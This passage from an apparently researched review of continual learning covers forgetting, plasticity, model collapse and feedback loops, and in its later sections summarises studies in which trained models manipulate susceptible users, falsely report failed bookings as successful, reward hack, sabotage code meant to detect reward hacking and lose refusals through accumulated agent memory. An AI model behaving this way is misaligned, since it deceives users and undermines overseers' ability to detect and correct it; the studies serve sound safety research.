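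In the delivery example, both weights mattered equally for rush-hour trips, so F = 1 for each. With s = 1 and a loss of half the squared error, training on the new trips stops at w₁ = 5 and w₂ = 10. The model then predicts 15 minutes for the old trips and 5 for the new ones, an error of 5 minutes on both. With s = 9, the error would be 1 minute on the old trips and 9 on the new ones. EWC can't find the solution that fits both because its penalty treats each weight separately, and so doesn't account for the fact that raising w₂ would compensate for lowering w₁. Recording how every pair of weights acts together would solve the problem for two weights, but a network with a billion weights has about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs.

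Gradient projection instead removes from each update the part that would change the model's outputs on old tasks. For rush-hour trips, the model's output depends only on w₁ + w₂, so each reduction in w₁ has to come with an equal rise in w₂, and the model moves from (10, 10) to (0, 20) without forgetting. But a model with two weights can move in only two directions, and the two tasks have now used up both, so it can't learn a third task. Large networks have many more directions, though each task still leaves fewer for later tasks.

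The third remedy is to give new tasks their own parameters. The delivery company could freeze w₁ and w₂ and add a third weight of −10 that applies only outside the rush hour. This prevents forgetting, but the network grows, and it usually needs each input to be labeled by task, which a chatbot's users don't do.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the common version for language models. It freezes a weight matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, thin matrices of width 8 contain about 65,000 weights, or 0.4% of the original number. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) cites earlier evidence that LoRA causes less forgetting than training all the weights and preserves more variety in the outputs. The small number of new weights also limits what a model can learn, and Transformer notes that LoRA works poorly for large changes in skill. If successive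 tasks all update the same small matrices, training on later tasks can also overwrite what the model learned from earlier ones.

Newer methods can greatly reduce forgetting without replay. In *Hippocampal consolidation without replay in fully fine-tuned networks* (2026), ordinary training on one task after another reached an average final accuracy of 41.3%, while the proposed method, DeltaHippo, reached 76.8%. The paper's comparison with replay methods covered ten tasks and three runs of each method, which is enough to detect a gap of this size but gives little evidence about performance after a hundred tasks.

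### Losing the ability to learn

A network could lose the ability to learn new tasks even if it forgot nothing. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2023) tested for this with a series of 2,000 simple tasks built from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In each task, the network learned to distinguish two kinds of object using 1,200 small training images. It went through those images 250 times, was tested on 200 new ones, and moved on to a different pair of objects. The whole series took about six million weight updates.

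The researchers scored the network only on the task it had just learned, so forgetting could not directly lower the score. The pairs came in random order, so later tasks were no harder on average. Accuracy still fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, which means the error rate roughly doubled. A linear network, which has no useful hidden layers, is about as accurate, so the deep network had lost the advantage of being deep.

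The decline was easy to miss at first because, with smaller step sizes, accuracy rose over the early tasks before it fell. The largest of the three reported step sizes gave the best results on the first two tasks, but its accuracy later fell below the linear network's. Someone choosing a step size from a short trial would therefore have picked one that did badly in the long run.

In this experiment, the researchers reset the output layer's incoming weights at every change of task, an advantage that a deployed system might lack. They did not reset them in a second experiment, which had up to 800 tasks. For each task, they scrambled the pixels of 60,000 images of handwritten digits in a new way, and the network saw each scrambled image once, without any signal that the task had changed. Plasticity declined across a range of step sizes, network sizes and rates of change. The widely used optimiser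 Adam made the decline worse, as did dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. A penalty on large weights helped, particularly when the researchers also added small random changes to the weights.

The version that Dohare and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024 links the decline to three changes inside the network. First, more units become inactive. A common type of unit outputs its weighted input when that is positive and zero otherwise. If the input becomes negative for every example, the output and its slope are always zero, so gradient descent can no longer change the unit's incoming weights. Second, the weights still in use grow, so a step of the same size changes them by a smaller fraction. A step of 0.01 changes a weight of 0.1 by a tenth but a weight of 10 by only a thousandth. Third, the units' outputs become more alike, which leaves later tasks with fewer distinct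 features to build on.

Ordinary training gives a network small random weights only once, at the start. Continual backpropagation, a remedy for the loss of the ability to learn, keeps supplying them. It tracks how useful each hidden unit is to the layers above, and after each example it replaces a small fraction of the units, choosing the least useful. A new unit gets random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, so it doesn't affect the output until training changes those outgoing weights. The method also protects new units from replacement for a while, since they would otherwise count as useless and be replaced at once. If the method replaces one unit in 10,000 per example, a layer of 100 units gets a new one every 100 examples.

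Dohare and colleagues report that the method appeared to preserve plasticity indefinitely, although they tested it only on sequences of finite length. The method does not solve forgetting and could make it worse. For example, a unit that mattered only for last winter's data looks useless in summer, so the method may replace it before winter returns.

Inactive units are probably only one cause of the loss of the ability to learn, since later work has added other explanations and remedies. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) refers to explanations based on the curvature of the loss and on "spectral collapse". *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) lists remedies that include adding new parameters, changing the optimiser and normalising the signals between layers.

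Researchers have also tried to measure plasticity directly. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as the fraction of a network's initial loss on a test task that training can remove in a fixed number of steps. If 100 steps reduce the loss from 2.0 to 0.5, plasticity is 75%. If the same number of steps later reduces the loss only from 2.0 to 1.4, plasticity has fallen to 30%. The comparison is fair only if the starting losses are similar, so the method builds its test tasks from small changes to the network's current outputs. An operator could run such a test on a copy of a deployed model without changing the original.

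It isn't clear how much of this applies to large language models, which start from extensive pretraining rather than random weights. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) fine-tuned language models on successive tasks and found that later tasks were mildly harder to fit, but the loss of plasticity was limited. That experiment restarted the optimiser at every task and was designed to isolate one mechanism, not to imitate years of use. I take the result as a reason to doubt that language models lose plasticity quickly, but it can't show that they would remain plastic over thousands of updates.

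### Why reinforcement learning can forget less

Developers usually adapt a trained language model in one of two ways. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce a fixed set of answers. On-policy reinforcement learning has the model generate its own answers and makes the rewarded ones more likely. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared how much each method makes a model forget.

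The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small language model, separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They also trained OpenVLA 7B, a model that controls robots, to pick up a can in simulation. They measured forgetting in the language model with six benchmarks unrelated to the training tasks, including tests of general knowledge, programming and following instructions. Because a run that learns little would also forget little, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting that each method achieved.

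With reinforcement learning, scores on the old benchmarks barely changed as the model improved at the new task. Supervised fine-tuning could reach similar scores on the new task, but only with substantial forgetting. The difference was greatest in mathematics, where even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp drop on the old benchmarks.

Their explanation is that reinforcement learning changes the model less. They measured the change with the KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions. If the original model assigns probability p to an answer and the trained model assigns it q, the divergence is the sum of p·log(p/q) over all answers. In the following made-up example, answers A and B are both correct and C is wrong.

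| | Original model | Correct, staying close | Correct, trained mostly on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 60% | 85% | 1% |
| Answer B | 10% | 14% | 98% |
| Answer C (wrong) | 30% | 1% | 1% |
| KL divergence from the original | 0 | 0.78 | 3.25 |

Both trained models are right 99% of the time. But supervised training on a dataset that happens to contain only answer B changes the model a lot without improving its accuracy. A model that learns from its own answers mostly produces A and is rewarded for it, so training doesn't push it away from A.

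To test this, the researchers trained a small network on a toy task: name any even digit when shown an even handwritten digit, and any odd digit when shown an odd one. They measured forgetting on pictures of clothing. A quadratic function of the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, regardless of the training method. They also used supervised fine-tuning to train a network on the correct labels that required the smallest change, and it forgot even less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. A network fine-tuned on the outputs of a reinforcement-learning run had the same trade-off as that run. The advantage therefore comes from what the model learns to output, not from reinforcement learning itself.

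These interventions are stronger evidence than the correlation, but they come from the toy task. In language models, the same kind of curve explained 71% of the variation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, repeats the figure of 0.96 and calls forgetting directly proportional to the divergence, a stronger claim than a quadratic fit supports. A model that has changed little on mathematics questions may also have changed more elsewhere.

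Lai and colleagues instead attribute reinforcement learning's lower forgetting to negative examples, since it also makes wrong answers less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues tested a version that learned only from correct answers, and it still stayed close to the original model. In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), supervised fine-tuning again caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning, although the reinforcement learning included an explicit penalty on the KL divergence. One of the paper's supervised methods used answers from the original model. Such answers become outdated as training changes the model, whereas on-policy learning generates new ones throughout.

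The parking experiment complicates the general claim, because PPO is also an on-policy method and it forgot how to park perpendicularly. This may be because the parking agents began with no skills, while the language model could already produce many correct answers and only had to choose them more often. A model that solves one problem in a thousand has few correct answers to reinforce, and learning a skill it lacks may require a larger change. Another drawback of staying close to the original model is that reinforcement learning can favour answers that are already likely and suppress rare but useful ones, according to a finding cited in *Learning without Overwriting*.

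### Self-distillation and other ways to update a language model

Self-distillation is meant to combine new information from outside with training on the model's own outputs. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a method called SDFT, in which one copy of the model, the teacher, is given a worked demonstration. Another copy, the student, writes an answer without the demonstration, and training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's. For example, a copy that is given the manual for a new software library can teach a copy that isn't. Because the teacher is the same model, its answers should be closer to the student's than a human's would be. But the method can pass on only what the model can do when given the demonstration, so if the teacher misinterprets the manual, the student learns the mistake.

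SEAL (Zweiger et al., 2025) lets a language model write its own training material. The model turns a new text into notes and then updates its weights on them, and reinforcement learning rewards notes that lead to better answers later. The model learns more from each text this way, but when the researchers applied such updates in sequence, its answers about earlier texts became worse.

Another approach is to change fewer weights. In sparse memory fine-tuning, the model has a large table of memory entries and uses only a few for each input. An update changes only the entries that the new text uses much more than other text does. This works like parameter separation without task labels, although two facts that use the same entries can still interfere with each other.

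Google has proposed models whose parts learn at different speeds. Its Titans architecture runs a frozen core beside a small memory network that updates when something unexpected appears. Nested Learning, from 2025, extends the idea to a range of update speeds, so fast parts absorb recent information while slow parts preserve older patterns. This resembles the separation of time scales in adaptive control, and here too developers would have to choose how quickly each part changes.

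Storing lessons outside the weights avoids overwriting the weights, but it doesn't remove the conflict between keeping old lessons and adapting to change. *Recurrent Harness for Agentic Continual Learning* (2026) studied agents that save lessons from past work and reuse them. It measured how much those lessons helped on the first case after a change in the data, before the agent could get any feedback, and on the cases that followed. On average, five existing methods did worse on that first case than using no stored experience. The proposed system, ReHarness, revises old lessons as well as adding new ones. Its revisions became smaller as conditions settled and larger again after a change.

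### Industrial data

Factory data have a practical advantage over most benchmarks, because the changes come from real machines. Sen, Goknil and colleagues (2023) tested replay on data from three industrial processes, including machining at Bosch. They split the Bosch data into five periods. A fixed model was not a safe default there, because its F1 score, which is lowered by both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.89 in the first period but between 0.03 and 0.49 in the others.

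Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues (2026), in *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning*, later tested a different method, ReCL, on predictive maintenance at Bosch. Factories often can't keep old examples because there is too much data or because rules restrict storing it, so ReCL recovers approximate examples from the model itself. For certain networks, the weights after training are close to a weighted sum of the gradients that individual training examples produce. ReCL starts with random noise and adjusts it until a weighted sum of its gradients is close to the trained weights. It then mixes the recovered examples with the new data, as in ordinary replay.

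The researchers ran tests on public image collections and a public industrial dataset, then on measurements from high-volume precision machining at Bosch, and finally on a stream of machine data from the company. They report large gains in all of them. Bosch's internal data makes the study more realistic than a test on handwritten digits, but harder for outsiders to repeat. The theory behind the reconstruction requires networks without some common components, such as bias terms and dropout.

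The method also has a privacy problem. If a company deletes old data because it isn't allowed to keep them, keeping a model that can rebuild those data may also break the rule, because the information is still in the weights.

### Short sequences, marked tasks and passive data

The number of tasks in these experiments varies enormously.

| Experiment | Tasks learned in sequence |
|---|---|
| Pairs of ImageNet objects (Dohare and colleagues) | 2,000 |
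| Scrambled digits (Dohare and colleagues) | up to 800 |
| Malicious software (*FreeMOCA*) | 10 |
| Simulated parking | 4 |
| Reinforcement learning against fine-tuning (Shenfeld and colleagues) | 1 per run |

The experiments with the longest task sequences use small networks, while the language-model comparison that best supports on-policy learning stops after one new task. A product that updates every two hours makes 4,380 updates a year. Most of those updates are much smaller than a new task, but small losses can accumulate. If each update removed 0.1% of what remained of an old ability, ten updates would remove about 1%, which most tests couldn't distinguish from noise, but a thousand would leave only about 37%. Real losses may level off long before that, but a test with ten tasks can't show whether they do.

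Most experiments also divide the data into tasks with clear boundaries. EWC saves a copy of the weights at the end of each task, and some of the experiments reset the output layer or the optimiser at that point. In deployment, a programming language changes gradually while some users keep working with the old version. An operator would have to decide when one task ends and the next begins, or use a method that doesn't require marked boundaries. The scrambled-digit experiment is an exception because the network received no signal when the task changed, but each change was still sudden and complete.

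Old tasks in a benchmark also remain valid. The correct labels for the digits a network learned first don't change, so any drop in accuracy on them counts as a failure. In deployment, a system should lose old knowledge that is wrong but keep other knowledge, such as how to refuse a dangerous request, even if it rarely appears in the new data. A single forgetting score can't show which kind of knowledge was lost.

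In nearly all of these tests, the model also has no influence on the examples it receives next. Misclassifying a photograph, for instance, doesn't change the photographs that follow. The parking agents affect what they see through their driving, but the researchers still decide which task comes next. This matters for remedies that replay old data, because a recommender's stored clicks depend on what it showed users at the time, so replaying them also replays the influence of its earlier versions. That may steady a feedback loop, as averaging over past data did in the theory of retraining, or it may keep an old mistake in the training data long after users' interests have changed.

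## Experiments: models that learn from their own effects

In the experiments on forgetting, researchers chose every new example. But a deployed system can influence its later training data by writing some of it, determining what its operator can observe, or changing the people whose reactions it learns from. Most experiments on these feedback loops use simulated worlds or users, although many of the models and some of the datasets are real.

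### Training on model-made data

Generative models now write some of the web text that developers use to train later models. Model collapse is the degradation in models that can result when this repeats over several generations.

The simplest experiment draws 100 numbers from a normal distribution and fits a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, which picks the mean and variance that make the sample most probable. It then discards the numbers, draws 100 new ones from the fitted distribution, and repeats. Maximum likelihood measures the spread around the sample's own mean, which lies closer to the sample than the true mean does, so its estimate averages only 99/100 of the true variance. After 100 generations, the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37% of the original. A typical run ends lower, at about 13%, because a few runs with large variances raise the average.

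Correcting the formula doesn't prevent the decline. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 keeps the expected variance constant, but chance still moves the variance up and down, and a rise of 10% followed by a fall of 10% leaves 99% of the original. A typical run now ends near 36% of the starting variance. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proved that with this corrected estimator and a fixed sample size, the variance goes to zero with probability 1.

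Rare outcomes can disappear much sooner. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of someone who rolls a die ten times, never gets a 2, and reweights the die to match the rolls. Ten rolls of a fair die miss the 2 about 16% of the time, and after the reweighting no later roll can produce one. If the rolling and reweighting continue, eventually only one face remains.

Shumailov and colleagues also tested a real language model, OPT-125m. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, then trained each later generation on text written by the previous one. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts real text less well. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reports that perplexity rose at first, then fell and levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. Later generations produced more text that was highly probable under the first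 model, but also some that the first model would never have written. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

The researchers generated the text with beam search, which may have contributed to the narrowing. Beam search looks for highly probable continuations, so even a perfect model would have produced less varied text than its training data.

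### Replacing old data or adding to them

In the bell-curve example, each generation's data replace the previous generation's. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with keeping the data from all earlier generations. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on a collection of short children's stories, and had each generation write a new collection of the same size. The loss on original test stories rose over the generations when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old ones.

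The accumulating models also had more data, which could have explained the difference. To test this, the researchers replaced the old stories with model-made ones but increased the number of stories to match. Those models still got worse, though more slowly.

A linear model shows why. In each generation, the fitted model labels the same inputs, adds new noise, and passes the labels to the next generation. If the new labels replace the old ones, every generation adds as much squared error as the first. If all labels accumulate, the labels from generation i make up only 1/i of the data when they arrive, so their noise adds only 1/i² as much squared error as the first generation's. The total is the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … times the first model's error, which never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times that error. The table gives the squared error as a multiple of the first model's.

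| Generation | New data replace old | Replace, with growing amounts | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

The bell curve behaves the same way. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) analyses the maximum-likelihood estimator when all earlier data stay in the pool. If the first 100 numbers are real and the model generates every later one, the expected variance never falls below 98% of the original. If each generation's data replace the previous generation's instead, it falls to 37% after 100 generations.

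The results from 2024 are therefore compatible. Gerstgrasser and colleagues reproduced the decline when they discarded old data, and Shumailov and colleagues found a smaller decline when they kept a tenth of the original data. The two groups disagree about whether keeping or discarding old data better resembles the web, where new pages are mostly added to old ones. A product that trains only on last month's conversations is closer to the experiments that discarded old data.

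Researchers also disagree about what counts as collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues examined 28 papers and found eight definitions, including any rise in error, error that grows without limit, and the loss of rare cases. In an experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues, an image generator's error on a standard measure doubled over five generations of accumulating data, then levelled off. They called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues thought it showed that accumulating data avoids collapse because the error stayed bounded. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the most catastrophic predictions depend on unrealistic conditions, but take the loss of rare cases seriously.

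A bounded error can still be harmful. In a further experiment by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, image models trained on accumulating pictures of faces slowly got worse, and their faces no longer seemed to include details such as glasses. The language experiment was also a mild test, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories in the vocabulary of a small child. The supposedly real data were therefore already model-made and had fewer rare cases to lose than human writing.

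Keeping the original data also doesn't guarantee a bounded error for every kind of model. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, proved that accumulating data keeps maximum-likelihood models close to the truth under certain smoothness conditions, if each generation adds enough samples. They also constructed models that violate the conditions and collapse quickly. In one case, the first model is excellent but the second has a substantial chance of being poor, even though half its training data are real. Barzilai and Shamir think that neural networks mostly meet the conditions, at least approximately. But one condition is that every small change to the parameters noticeably changes the predicted probabilities, which seems doubtful for large networks because many different settings of the weights give nearly the same output.

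### How much fresh data is enough?

Most developers keep collecting new human data, but they can't reliably separate them from model-made data. Turgeman and Tirer therefore studied a pool in which each new batch mixes the two and the estimator treats them alike. The estimates converge to the truth exactly when the following sum is infinite:

Σ (new real data in round t) / (all data after round t).

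With batches of equal size, this is roughly the sum over t of the real share divided by t. Any fixed share above zero is therefore enough, and Hardt derives the same condition for language models with unlimited samples. A share that shrinks like 1/ln t is also enough, but one that shrinks like 1/√t is not.

However, convergence can be extremely slow. If a share p of each batch is real data, round t moves the pool's average about p/t of the remaining distance towards the truth. Over many rounds, that distance shrinks in proportion to t⁻ᵖ, and the squared error in proportion to t⁻²ᵖ. When p is above one half, ordinary sampling noise shrinks more slowly than this, so the noise determines how fast the error falls.

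| Model-made share of each batch | Growth in the pool needed to halve the squared error |
|---|---|
| 25% | 2 times |
| 75% | 4 times |
| 90% | 32 times |
| 99% | about 10¹⁵ times |

When 99% of the data are model-made, the guarantee has no practical value. A reliable detector could therefore be very useful when model-made data dominate, but when they make up less than 50%, it would improve accuracy only by a limited factor.

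Turgeman and Tirer tested the theory by repeatedly training a diffusion model, a common type of image generator, on a standard collection of small photographs. Models trained on any mixture that included real images improved on the first model, and they improved faster when the mixture had more real images. When a large share of the images were model-made, however, the improvement eventually stopped, which the theory doesn't predict. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) studied diffusion models that train each generation on a mixture of fresh data and the current model's output. The distribution stayed stable when 90% of the data were fresh.

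A proof by Dohmatob and colleagues, cited in *Context Collapse* (2026), seems to contradict these results. It shows that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. Barzilai and Shamir point out that this proof concerns a different problem. It covers a single round of training in which some labels come from a fixed, faulty source. If one label in a thousand is faulty in the same way, collecting more data with the same mixture leaves the faulty share unchanged. In the accumulating pools, by contrast, the model that writes the new data improves as the pool improves.

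None of these experiments includes people who choose which outputs to publish. Barzilai and Shamir cite studies in which even minimal feedback about the truth greatly reduced the risk of collapse. Selection can also add bias, particularly if the system influences what gets selected.

### Patrols that produce the records that direct patrols

A system can distort its data without generating any of it, by deciding where the data are collected. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) models this with an urn containing balls of two colours, one for each of two neighbourhoods. Each day, the police department draws a ball, sends a patrol to the matching neighbourhood, and puts the ball back. If the patrol discovers a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour.

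Suppose patrols discover a crime on 60% of visits to neighbourhood A and 50% of visits to B, and the urn starts with 100 balls for each neighbourhood. Sending patrols in proportion to these rates would give A 54.5% of them. But A gains balls both because it has slightly more crime and because it gets more patrols. Ignoring chance fluctuations, A's share reaches 61% after about 4,300 patrols and 72% after about 61,500. In the long run it approaches 100%.

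If the two rates are equal, the share settles at a value that depends on early luck. With one ball of each colour at the start, every final split is equally likely. The department's records would then appear to show a lasting difference between two identical neighbourhoods.

The correction discards some discoveries. After a patrol discovers a crime, the department draws a second ball and adds the new ball only if the second is the other colour. Let p be A's share of the urn. The probability of adding a ball for A is now p × 0.6 × (1 − p), and for B it is (1 − p) × 0.5 × p. Both contain the factor p(1 − p), so the department adds balls for A and B in the ratio 6 to 5, and A's share settles at 54.5%. In effect, the method gives less weight to discoveries in places the department was more likely to patrol.

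Ensign and colleagues also used data from Oakland to simulate the published PredPol algorithm, which forecasts where crime will occur. It developed the same runaway loop, and the correction worked again. Adding crimes reported by residents weakened the loop, because those reports don't depend on where patrols go, but did not remove it while the system also learned from crimes that patrols discovered.

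The correction removes only the bias that comes from the number of patrols. If officers record a minor offence in one neighbourhood and ignore it in another, the urn settles at the ratio of recorded offences. The correction also needs some patrols in every neighbourhood, because a neighbourhood without them produces no discoveries to reweight.

Evidence from real cities is less direct. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) cites an investigation that found PredPol disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods in the United States. This is consistent with a runaway loop, but biased historical records could have produced the same pattern in the first forecast. Telling these explanations apart would require records of the forecasts over time and of what police found on each patrol.

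### Recommenders that change what users like

The crime rates in the urn model are fixed, so better sampling eventually reveals them, but a recommender may change the interests it measures. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) analysed users whose interest in an item changes after the system shows it to them. They called a loop degenerate if the user's interests move arbitrarily far from where they started.

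In an invented example, a user has an interest score s in each of 20 videos and clicks on a video with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Each click raises that video's score by 0.1, and each time the user ignores the video, its score falls by 0.1. The user's favourite starts at s = 0.2, which gives a 55% chance of a click. Ignoring random fluctuations, this rises to about 89% after 50 showings. A recommender that always shows the favourite therefore turns a slight preference into a strong one in 50 rounds.

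If the recommender picks videos at random instead, each appears once in 20 rounds, and the same change takes about 1,000 rounds. Random exploration therefore delays the shift in this example but does not prevent it. Jiang and colleagues also found that exploration slowed degeneration in their simulations, as did a steadily growing supply of new items. Higher accuracy did not protect against degeneration, since the loop degenerated fastest when the recommender knew the users' interests perfectly and always showed their favourites.

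Exploration helps more when a system's error is in its own estimates. If a recommender underrates a video because it has rarely shown it, a few random showings will correct the estimate. But this wouldn't have helped the recommender in the first section that was stuck on genre A, because its users would come to prefer B only after getting used to it. A few random showings would have confirmed that A was better. The operator would have had to promote B long enough to change people's tastes, and accept fewer clicks in the meantime.

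All the users in these experiments were simulated, and the result depends on how their interests respond to what they are shown. If people grow tired of what they see often, showing them an item lowers their interest in it, and the feedback loop corrects itself.

### An incentive that nobody wrote into the objective

These recommenders change their users as a side effect. A learner can also come to favour an action because it changes the data in a way that increases its reward. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses a small simulation to test when this happens. One action gives a reward now, and the other leads to a better situation on the next step. The designers want the learner to consider only the immediate reward, so it passes the test if it chooses the first action.

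In a simplified version with invented numbers, taking the reward earns 1 point today, and investing earns nothing today but 3 points tomorrow. A learner that compares only today's points will take the reward. But developers often train many copies in parallel and periodically replace the weakest with altered versions of the strongest. A copy that always invests earns 3 points a day and a copy that never does earns 1, so selecting by total reward spreads investing through the population. The selection introduces the incentive to invest, since nobody told any copy to value the future.

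In the researchers' experiments, this kind of selection led some learners to exploit their influence on later steps. Some Q-learning agents also failed the test, even though they were set to ignore future rewards. In a simulated recommender, stronger selection raised scores by changing which users stayed and what they liked.

The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves the copies between environments after every step. A copy that invests then leaves the 3 points to whichever copy comes next, so investing no longer makes it look successful. The method greatly reduced the failures in the simulations. It may be difficult to apply to a product, where constantly moving users between versions would also prevent the company from measuring legitimate long-term benefits. It also doesn't help when a model benefits from its influence within a single conversation, before any swap.

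### Training on feedback from susceptible users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested influence within conversations. They trained real language models by reinforcement learning, but other language models played the users and supplied the ratings. The settings included therapy-like conversations, help with bookings, advice on actions, and political questions.

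The trained models reliably learned harmful ways to get good ratings. In the therapy setting, a model could encourage a user's drug use when the user wanted encouragement. In the booking setting, it could claim that a failed booking had succeeded, because the user gave the rating before finding out.

When the researchers reduced the share of users who rewarded such behaviour to only 2%, the models still learned to recognise and manipulate those users, while behaving appropriately with the rest. The invented ratings below illustrate why a small share can be enough.

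| Behaviour | Rating from 2% susceptible users | Rating from the other 98% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.600 |
| Manipulates everyone | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.214 |
| Manipulates only susceptible users | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.606 |

Manipulating every user would sharply lower the average rating, so training would discourage it. Manipulating only the susceptible users raises the average by 0.006, so training still favours it. An operator watching the average would hardly notice the change, and testers who behaved like ordinary users would see a normal assistant. If susceptible users are rarer, the model takes longer to learn the strategy, but the strategy still raises the average rating.

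The researchers tried adding ordinary safety training between rounds and using another language model to filter out harmful conversations before training. Both mitigations helped in some settings. In others, the remaining harmful behaviour became harder to detect, because training still rewarded any manipulation that passed the filter.

The experiment shows what training can produce when such users exist, but it can't show how many real people would reward the behaviour or how visible their susceptibility would be. It is a concrete version of a hypothetical case from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, in which CodeBot becomes less willing to refuse because agreement satisfies users. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025, which the next section examines, involved real users.

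### Ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals

Safety behaviour can also decline when nobody rewards anything harmful. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two models on public collections of harmless instructions and answers. They gave the models 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 judge the answers. After fine-tuning on one collection, the share of harmful answers rose from about 5% to about 30% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 0.3% to 16% for Llama-2-7b-Chat.

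This resembles the forgetting described in the previous section. The new data contained few refusals, so it did little to preserve refusing, and training on it rewarded compliance with every instruction. High learning rates and small batches made the decline worse. Mixing safety examples into the training data reduced it, but the fine-tuned models generally remained less safe than the originals.

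These models are old, and the experiment tested one large change instead of many small ones. But it used a commercial fine-tuning service and ordinary data, so the conditions were close to those a company would face when adapting a model for its own purposes.

The content of the new data also matters. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The same code had no such effect when the user in the examples had asked for insecure code for a class. A coding assistant that learns from accepted suggestions could encounter similar examples, since users often accept code without noticing its flaws. However, these examples would be mixed with much more sound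 code.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning instead of fixed examples. They gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in coding environments that Anthropic had used for its own models and that were vulnerable to the cheats. The model learned to reward hack, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. After that, it also behaved badly in other tests. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases.

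Ordinary safety training afterwards made the model behave well in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved in tasks where it acted as an agent. Testing it only on conversations would have missed this. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, but did not stop the cheating.

### Agents that change their own memory, tools or weights

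In the fine-tuning experiments, researchers chose the data or the training environment. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) instead examined agents that generate some of their own experience and learn from it. These agents trained on tasks they had set themselves, kept memories of earlier work, made and reused tools, or revised their own procedures. The language models were real, but the tasks came from benchmarks and constructed scenarios.

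The largest reported change in refusals occurred in a coding agent whose weights stayed fixed. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for malicious code before it had accumulated experience and 54.4% afterwards. Its memories came from ordinary programming work, where carrying out the request had been the right response. The share of malicious requests it completed successfully rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, less than the fall in refusals, because many of its attempts failed.

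Memory could also give an agent the wrong idea of success. In one scenario, a customer-service agent's memory contained records in which refunds went with high satisfaction, and the agent began offering refunds to customers who hadn't asked for them. The incentive was the same as in the simulated booking service, but here it changed the agent's behavior through a few notes in memory instead of thousands of training steps.

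Agents often failed to notice that a script that was safe for one task could expose private information when reused for another. They also adopted outside code that contained hidden malicious instructions. Agents whose weights were trained on tasks they had generated themselves also tended to become less safe, even though those tasks contained no deliberate attacks.

The mitigations only partly worked. When the coding agent was told to treat its memories as references rather than rules, it refused more often, but still less than it had originally. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) studied simulated settings in which breaking a rule was rewarded. Models with additional alignment training still became more likely to break the rule as they gained experience, and when several agents could observe one another, successful violations spread between them.

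Clearing the coding agent's memory would restore the tested version but also delete everything useful the agent had learned. To restore an agent that has retrained its weights, the operator needs a saved checkpoint and has to know which checkpoint came before the decline.

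## Deployed systems that keep learning

In the simulations described in the previous sections, researchers decided how users, drivers and rival firms would react. Deployed products learn from real people, and outsiders see little of that learning. Most public evidence comes from companies describing their own products.

### How common is learning from live use?

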